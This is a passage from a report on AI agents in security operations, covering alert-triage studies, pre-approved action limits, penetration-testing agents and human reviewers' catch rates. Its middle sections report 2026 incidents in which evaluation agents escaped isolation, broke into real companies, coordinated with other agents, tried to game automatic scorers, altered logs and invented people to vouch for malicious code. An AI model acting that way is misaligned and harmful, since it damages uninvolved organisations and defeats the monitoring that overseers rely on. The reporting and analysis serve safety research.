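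*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which agents started from one alert and had to decide which records to search. The test used 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. It compared five ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest made up to three searches and then answered. The others searched for longer, took a vote among several investigations or reviewed their own verdicts. The simplest performed best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

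Empty searches accounted for many of the misses. One design dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% of those for which they found at least one record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong period or machine. Antipov similarly points out that if a network log never arrived, the agent cannot determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server. When one agent reviewed its own verdicts, it corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 right ones into mistakes.

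Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the work among three agents. The first decides which evidence to collect and commits to a verdict. The second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. The third makes the decision or asks for more evidence, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. Its published scores imply about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts, so it performed much like the 99% agent in the example above. That is good enough to choose alerts for a person to read, but at a base rate of 0.31%, about four in five of the alerts it chose would be false alarms.

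The test was also easier than it appears from these numbers. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A fixed instruction to pass on alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would detect quieter attacks, such as a login with a stolen password. The researchers also tested the new system on the same alerts that had guided its design.

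### Studies in working security teams

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of an agent in a university SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month project and built the agent around the team's routine. The agent could search records and draft a report, but it could not change any system or close a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert). Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets in the final four months.

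The analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. Whenever they rejected the recommended action, they chose to take no action. They closed 26 of the 40 alerts that the agent had called uncertain as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved a type of connection that looks suspicious in isolation but is normal on a network where students run their own devices.

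These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy, because the analysts had read the agent's draft before deciding and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. In seven cases the agent called an alert malicious and the analyst called it harmless. The researchers considered one a clear error by the agent and the other six matters of judgement. In another ticket, the agent invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered only by asking where it had come from.

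Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. The evidence is thin because they compared recorded times with the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took by hand. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, within that analyst's estimate for complex tickets but well above the eight minutes estimated for routine ones. Interruptions inflated the recorded times, but the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, which may have made it look better than it was. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for the study, so no vendor had a stake in the result, though the researchers were evaluating their own tool.

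The clearest change was that analysts used the agent more once the researchers made its work easier to check. In the first four weeks, analysts had used it on only three tickets, partly because they could not tell a real search result from an invented one. The researchers then attached screenshots of the pages behind each search, and by the last four weeks analysts were using the agent on 48% of tickets. They had the same kind of evidence as before, but no longer had to repeat a search to trust it.

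Larger studies come from Microsoft, which sells the product they evaluate. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar organisations that had not. Security Copilot is an assistant that summarises incidents and helps analysts search logs. In the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster than the comparison group, but there was no significant difference in the first two months. The study covered only incidents resolved within 12 hours. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as a bigger security budget, could have caused the improvement. They did not measure whether the analysts' verdicts were correct.

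Randomised trials give better evidence of cause. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that analysts in one such trial worked 22% to 26% faster with AI, but that experts were about 26% slower on a response task. Experts may gain less from help with a task they already do quickly, and they lose time if they have to redo the AI's work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes Microsoft's trial of Security Copilot as an unblinded evaluation by a vendor, so the trial's reported gains in speed and accuracy need independent confirmation. The same survey describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts, who used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands and to write or edit text. In all of these studies, analysts still made the decisions, so the results provide no direct evidence on agents that contain attacks on their own.

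### Alerts that nobody investigates

Comparing an agent with a careful analyst can be too strict, because many alerts are never seen by an analyst. Antipov cites a February 2026 survey of 1,450 practitioners by Vectra AI, which sells detection tools. Respondents reported an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day, 63% of which received no attention. According to The Next Web, teams ignore or dismiss up to 30% of alerts.

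The Illinois records suggest that the problem is real, whatever the exact share. Even after automatic blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained for a SOC of nine people. That is more than 1,500 alerts per person, which would take over 25 hours at one minute each.

Vectra's respondents leave about 1,890 alerts a day unread. If the 99% agent investigated only those, and 0.31% were real, it would pass on about 25, including six real threats. An analyst could investigate all 25 in about 12 hours, at half an hour each. The unread alerts probably contain fewer real threats than average, since analysts tend to start with the most worrying ones, but even a mediocre agent would find some attacks that the SOC now misses.

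This argument supports letting an agent read and pass on alerts more strongly than it supports letting it close them. Someone investigating a later incident may return to an unread alert, but is less likely to recheck one marked "investigated, harmless". A SOC can avoid this by recording which alerts only an agent has examined.

However, reading every alert would still miss some attacks. Network alerts did not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. Three of the four triggered no alerts, and the only alerts for the fourth were unrelated to the attack. The SOC learned of all four from users or other sources.

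### The argument from speed

Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, argued at the RSA security industry conference in March 2026 that approval by a person is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". He said breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first entry and their move to another system, had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds (Witts, *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, 2026). Google Cloud sells security products, so it benefits if customers believe only AI can keep up.

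The under-30-seconds figure describes the fastest attacks. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. If an agent investigated an alert in three minutes and a manager on duty replied within ten, the SOC would have a good chance of stopping an average intruder but no chance of stopping the fastest. Even with full authority to act, the agent would still be too late for a 27-second breakout because of the time it takes to investigate. Only a rule that fires almost immediately could stop an attack that fast.

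Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, give mixed evidence on how much response speed matters. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes how quickly one group of intruders can pass access to another. Mandiant warns that such handovers can quickly turn a "minor" alert into a major compromise, which is a reason to investigate minor alerts promptly. Yet Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time intruders spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term spies and North Korean IT workers. A ten-minute wait for approval makes little difference when an intruder has already been inside for two weeks.

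Approval is often a small part of the delay. In the Illinois attack, nearly three and a half hours passed between the first alert and containment because nobody recognised the attack sooner. More of the centre's attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. An agent that investigated at 3:44 and woke an analyst could have avoided most of the delay, even without authority to disconnect the server.

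Speed matters for patching too, but on a longer timescale. A later report by CrowdStrike (2026) found that attackers linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. That leaves time for a person to approve an urgent patch, but the patch can't wait for a weekly approval meeting.

### Approval in advance

Quickly containing the wrong system can do as much damage as responding slowly to an attacker. With the 99% agent and a base rate of 0.31%, each correct containment comes with about 3.2 wrong ones. Leaving aside the cost of the analyst's time, immediate action is worthwhile only if the damage it prevents per real attack is at least 3.2 times the damage caused by a wrong containment. It would have to save about $325 per attack if wrongly isolating a laptop costs $100, and about $325,000 if wrongly disconnecting a server costs $100,000.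 The $2,000 cost of delay in the earlier live-attack example would justify isolating the laptop but not disconnecting the server.

A company can get much of the speed without accepting the larger risk by using an action envelope, a set of actions that an accountable person approves in advance and an agent may then take without asking. The idea is older than AI agents. As Antipov notes, security teams have long used software that runs response plans written beforehand. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy an action should have: its consequences, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether someone can verify that it was right, and how exposed it is to manipulation by an attacker. A medium-sized company might apply them like this:

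| Action | Agent's authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside internet address | Up to one hour, except for listed customers and suppliers | The block expires by itself |
| Sign a user out and require a new login | Any ordinary account | The user can return within minutes |
| Isolate a staff laptop | Up to five an hour, with human review within 30 minutes | An analyst can reconnect it |
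| Disconnect a payment server | Only with approval | A mistake stops the business |
| Wipe a machine | Only with approval | Nobody can undo it |

The envelope works only if the agent can identify each machine, and Antipov points out that many companies lack an accurate list of their equipment. Attackers can also exploit an envelope. If five failed logins automatically disable an account, an attacker can lock out the whole security team by entering wrong passwords. Hourly limits and a list of protected accounts reduce that risk.

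Some companies already allow containment of this kind. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, told the conference that the company removes people from certain responses when it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product, released in July, that automatically contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high. Neither source covers how often these systems act against innocent users.

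#### Automatic blocking in Illinois

The research centre's blocking system, which follows fixed rules and uses no AI agent, gives a better idea of how often such rules are wrong. Between December 2020 and July 2022 it handled 6.5 million alerts, or 44.9% of the total, without involving an analyst. Its designers intended it to act only on patterns that strongly suggested an attack, but Yang and colleagues' figures imply that about 39% of the alerts it blocked had an innocent explanation. Some of these came from security companies scanning the network with permission.

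A person who approved each block might have prevented many of those mistakes, but would have had to review more than 11,000 alerts a day. The high error rate was tolerable because the system blocked addresses only for a limited period, and delaying an authorised scan usually does little harm. "High confidence" is therefore a poor reason on its own to let software act without approval, and the limited harm from a mistake was a better one.

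If the system had been allowed to isolate any internal machine that scanned 250 others within seconds, it could have limited the database attack by cutting off the server at 3:44 instead of 7:11. However, Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had triggered scanning alerts but were not on the SOC's list of authorised scanners. At least some belonged to researchers' web crawlers and to legitimate scanners run by other departments. The SOC would have needed to identify those machines first or accept that the rule would sometimes interrupt research.

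### When one step reaches every machine

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon security software, which has deep access to the computers it protects. The update contained data for recognising attacks, and an automatic check had missed the fault. When Falcon tried to use the data, it read memory it should not have accessed and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

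No AI agent was involved, but agents that respond to attacks often need similar access. The outage also shows a weakness in judging actions only by whether people can reverse them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and could not restart normally to receive the fix. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time, which took days in some organisations.

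CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. Afterwards, it began releasing such updates in stages so that a fault would show up on a small group of machines first. An action envelope similarly needs to limit how many machines an agent can act on at once. Isolating one laptop is easy to reverse, but an agent that misreads a routine software update as an attack could isolate ten thousand laptops in a minute, including the ones analysts would need to reconnect the rest.

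## Penetration testing and agents that went beyond their authorised targets

An agent that carries out penetration tests can harm organisations that never agreed to be tested, whereas a response agent that isolates the wrong laptop harms the company that chose to use it. In 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during exercises meant to measure how well the models could hack.

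### What a target list leaves open

A tester who guesses a weak password and logs in to a server is doing the work the client is paying for if the client owns the server and the scope covers it, but has probably committed a crime if the server belongs to another company. The commands are the same in both cases, so technical skill alone does not help a tester or an agent tell them apart. They need to know who owns the server and what the owner agreed to.

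A written list of authorised targets doesn't settle every decision a human tester has to make. A client's website may keep its files with a cloud provider that hasn't agreed to the test. A password found on the client's server may also open an account at a supplier. The list may include an outdated address that now belongs to someone else. A tester who gets into a customer database has to decide how many records to open, since one may be enough to prove the weakness. Even a routine scan can overload an old machine that people depend on. When in doubt, a good tester stops and phones the client.

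### How an agent compared with professional testers

Agents are attractive for penetration testing because skilled testers are expensive. A typical test lasts one or two weeks, so a company that pays for one test a year goes untested for most of the year. An agent could test the company's software after every change, and it can follow several leads at once.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten professionals with several agents on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and could work for up to 10 hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising model to hand tasks to other models and tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it. One version used only GPT-5 and another combined several models, all from 2025.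 The researchers scored the professionals and agents on how difficult and how serious their valid findings were.

| Tester | Findings reported | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| All ten professionals | 71 | 69 | 25.4 to 111.4 | about $60 |

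The better version of ARTEMIS came second, outscoring nine of the ten professionals, but it cost almost as much per hour as a professional. The study's summary compares $18 an hour for some versions with $60 for a professional, a figure based on the average US salary. However, the $18 version came seventh, and five of its 11 reports were false.

Both versions of ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals, who were wrong in about 3% of theirs. In one case ARTEMIS treated a web server's routine "OK" response as proof that it had logged in, when the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately. But working without a screen also helped the agent get into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page.

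The hourly prices cover only the AI models. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time, while someone in the university's IT department monitored the network. If the watcher earned $60 an hour, the cheaper version would cost $78 an hour and the better one $119. One person watching four of the cheaper agents would reduce the cost to $33 an hour per agent, if that person could follow all four. Models have improved since, and AISI's recent median of $168 for a complete break-in suggests that the agent now accounts for a small share of the total cost and the watcher for a larger share than before.

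None of the agents left the authorised scope. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because only five agent runs produced any findings. An agent that strayed in 8% of its runs would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing five runs without straying.

XBOW used people at a later stage. In 2025 its staff reviewed some 1,060 machine-written findings before submitting them through HackerOne. At half an hour each, that would take about 530 hours. Such a review can stop false reports from wasting a company's time, but it cannot keep an agent within scope, because the agent has already carried out the attack by then. If an agent goes out of scope and finds nothing, there may be no report to review.

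### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its live infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI tools did much of the work of detecting and analysing the attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacking agents were its own.

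OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents had to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, to prove they had broken in. OpenAI said the prompts encouraged the models to pursue advanced attacks. It had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

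The agents got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI says they gained administrator-level control of part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

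METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Many had tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. They were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make it accept an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's report places more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. METR's account of the agents' motives is provisional, because its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

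OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the main attack ended, but it had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders shut down an internal service after discovering that agents had taken control of it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to Hugging Face began the next day. People could have halted the agents at any point in this period, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

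OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to use.

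The incident also raises a problem for anyone who relies on a later audit. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had made part of the record misrepresent what they did. These were small trials intended to mislead the automatic scorer, and METR saw little sign that agents wanted to deceive people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. An auditor still needs a log that the agent cannot alter, whatever the agent's motive.

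### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three break-ins found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic discovered a fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while collecting records for METR. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the attacks.

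In each exercise, Claude had to find a flag on a machine in a fictional company. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible. The prompt did not specify which systems were in scope.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth by September |
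| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it, then entered a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
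| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been misinformed about the internet, so they had some reason to treat what they found there as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

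The revision rests partly on experiments with Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model had written that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the history of the task, they were much more likely to judge that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but tended to discount it in the middle of a task.

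Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because its name matched and it was reachable over the network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped more here than a better ability to recognise real systems.

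### Other incidents in 2026

The Claude exercises came from Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. On 5 August Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems during a test. Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular that had given the model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

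*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account in which Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said that the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real, but the public evidence for this comes from Google itself, which has the most to gain from the claim. Google knew about the incidents in July but confirmed them only in September, after the newspaper asked. It had decided that they did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm.

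AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that its monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran.

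### How far faulty tests explain the break-ins

Mistakes by the testers clearly contributed. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same testing company, Irregular. Its exercises also led to a break-in by an OpenAI model, after the fictional target's name turned out to match a real website. So the incidents are closer to one fault with many consequences than to independent discoveries by four developers.

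A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". This is a judgement about who should have prevented the break-ins, and it leaves open whether the models' own behaviour contributed.

In two of the cases, the agents seem to have crossed limits set for them. OpenAI's agents had no open path to the internet and reached it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, unlike the models at Anthropic and Meta, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The AISI agents had permission to use the internet, and their prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems they could not. However, the prompt did not explain how they could and could not use the open internet, according to OpenAI (2026). Some prompts also wrongly implied that the exercise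 had no legitimate solution. But AISI found that agents sometimes went beyond their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Misconfiguration is also a weak excuse for a penetration-testing agent that attacks unauthorised targets. Clients commission these tests because they expect to find forgotten connections, wrong settings and unintended access. A tester who treats every reachable machine as a permitted target will eventually attack one that doesn't belong to the client.

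### Skill and restraint

Better hacking skill would not have prevented any of these incidents. The agents were usually skilled enough to break in but misjudged whether they should. Greater skill can also make such an error more damaging. Opus 4.7 needed only basic techniques to enter a badly protected company, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face found new flaws in well-defended systems.

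Models of similar ability can differ in restraint. Anthropic's internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, but it stopped after identifying its target as real. This may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the improvement, and found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning. The 30% is hard to translate into a rate for real networks, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

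Training can also make agents more likely to go beyond their authorised targets. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one training run that contributed to the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. The model was a prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of it and of the models derived from it. It also moved the affected versions into restricted storage. A client therefore cannot assume that a model with more training will be more likely to stay within scope.

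### What carries over to commercial tests

Most commercial tests differ from these exercises in ways that should reduce the risk. The client agrees a written scope, and nobody tells the agent that the network is not real. Companies can also keep safeguards that the laboratories switched off. When OpenAI repeated part of its test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

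However, a testing company cannot keep every safeguard. Anthropic reports that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, but a filter that blocks hacking in general would also block an authorised test. In the university study by Lin and colleagues, two of the agents refused the task outright. A company that loosens these filters to make an agent useful gives up some of the protection that ordinary use has over laboratory testing.

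Commercial tests can also recreate the pressure that OpenAI and AISI both identified. An agent instructed to break into a well-defended network faces an impossible task if it cannot find a way in within the scope. A human tester in that position reports that the defences held. A client needs evidence that the agent will do the same, and a high success rate on solvable exercises does not provide it.

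The value of a human watcher depends heavily on how often agents leave the authorised scope. Suppose a watcher costs $60 an hour for a 20-hour test, or $1,200 in all, and stops 80% of the agents that leave it. If agents do so in 8% of runs, as they did in AISI's exercise, the watcher is worth paying for when the average break-in at the wrong organisation would cost more than about $19,000. If commercial safeguards reduce the rate a hundredfold, that threshold rises to about $1.9 million. Nobody has published a rate for commercial tests, so a company cannot yet tell which threshold is closer to its own.

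Network controls outside the agent can do part of a human supervisor's work more cheaply, by blocking all traffic except to the client's listed addresses. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its exercises. Such controls would have stopped an agent from reaching a company that merely shared its target's name. They would not help an agent decide how many customer records to open on a machine it is allowed to attack. They can also be bypassed, and the break-in at Hugging Face began with agents that got past such a barrier.

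## How well people catch agents' mistakes

The value of a reviewer or watcher depends on the catch rate (q), which is the chance that a check stops a wrong action. Many checks look worthwhile at an assumed rate of 80%. In recent experiments with AI agents, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the mistakes and unsafe requests they encountered, and few of them worked in security.

A manager who counts only completed reviews can't tell how many mistakes the reviewers catch. Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 actions and people check every action. If they catch 80% of the mistakes, 10 get through. If they catch 30%, 35 get through. At $50 a check, the review costs $500,000 either way, which is $12,500 per mistake caught at the higher rate and about $33,000 at the lower one.

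### Why people miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by disabling an employee's account because an agent called a login malicious, even though the employee's travel records explain the login. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the machine did not flag, such as an intrusion behind an alert the agent closed.

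Complacency means checking less because the machine is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, but still noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a better agent's mistakes. If an agent is wrong once in 50 actions and people catch 80% of its mistakes, 40 get through in 10,000 actions. If a new version makes a quarter as many mistakes, or one in 200 actions, but people catch only 30% of them, 35 still get through.

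The classic findings on complacency are older and come from studies of other machines, such as autopilots and industrial controls. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they normally do for a SOC analyst. They also found that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training does not remove it. Watching for rare failures is hard even without other work. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, several studies show that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, which is roughly what watching a penetration-testing agent all day requires.

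Approval fatigue is more specific to software that asks for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests. By August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

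Approval requests can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about coding agents and found that weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading such a request more carefully would not help much unless the user also opened the script.

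### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its standard display shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and could step in whenever they liked. The result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list recipes and ten of twelve to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer. An agent that investigates alerts can make the same kind of mistake by filling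 a gap in the logs with a guess.

The second study tested three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A list of steps can look sensible even when one of them contains a mistake, such as searching the right log for the wrong day.

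In the third study, a new display combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking a requirement brought up the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the rest. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

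With the new display, people who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. But those who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One possible cause is that the checklist repeated the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for requirements the agent had wrongly recorded as complete. The groups were small and the tasks were unrelated to security, so the 54% is a poor estimate for a SOC. The study is better evidence that a display can make reviewers faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors.

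### Measurements in security work

Few studies directly measure how well security staff catch agents' mistakes. Studies of how an AI's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions are "scant", according to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026). In the best available trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group saw the verdicts and reasons of an agent sold by Microsoft, Bono's employer. A second group worked without the agent, and a third received the emails in the order the agent would have put them, without knowing why.

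The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible false reason. Each analyst received one malicious email that the agent called harmless. Analysts working without the agent missed it 17% of the time. Seeing the wrong verdict raised that to 46%, even though the analysts knew that about one in twenty "harmless" verdicts was wrong.

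Seeing the verdicts also helped analysts when the agent was right about a harmless email. They recognised 86% of these emails as harmless, compared with 65% without its help. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups made the same mistake about equally often, at 54% and 48%. Bono concluded that analysts were not simply approving the agent's malicious verdicts, and recommended that they skip the emails it considers harmless, which is how the product normally works.

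Following that recommendation saves time, but people would then catch none of the attacks the agent missed, instead of 54%. If five in every 100 "harmless" verdicts were wrong, reviewing all 100 would stop two or three malicious emails and raise about 13 false alarms. A company that loses little from each missed email could reasonably skip the review, but a bank might not if a single stolen password could badly damage it.

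Catch rates can be far lower when people approve single commands. In the study that Anthropic published when it made automated checks the default in Claude Code, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate of 13.6%, people would miss about 43 of the 50 mistakes in the opening example.

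Anthropic was using the result to justify asking people for approval less often, and the testers had little reason to protect a test environment that was not theirs. A developer working on a company's live system would probably be more careful. The fall during sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest.

The evidence on reviewers of AI-written code is less direct. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. That research did not test how often a separate reviewer catches a bad patch. Nobody seems to have published how often maintainers catch mistakes in AI patches, or how often managers catch mistakes in the containment actions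 they are asked to approve during an attack.

### Checking everything or checking a sample

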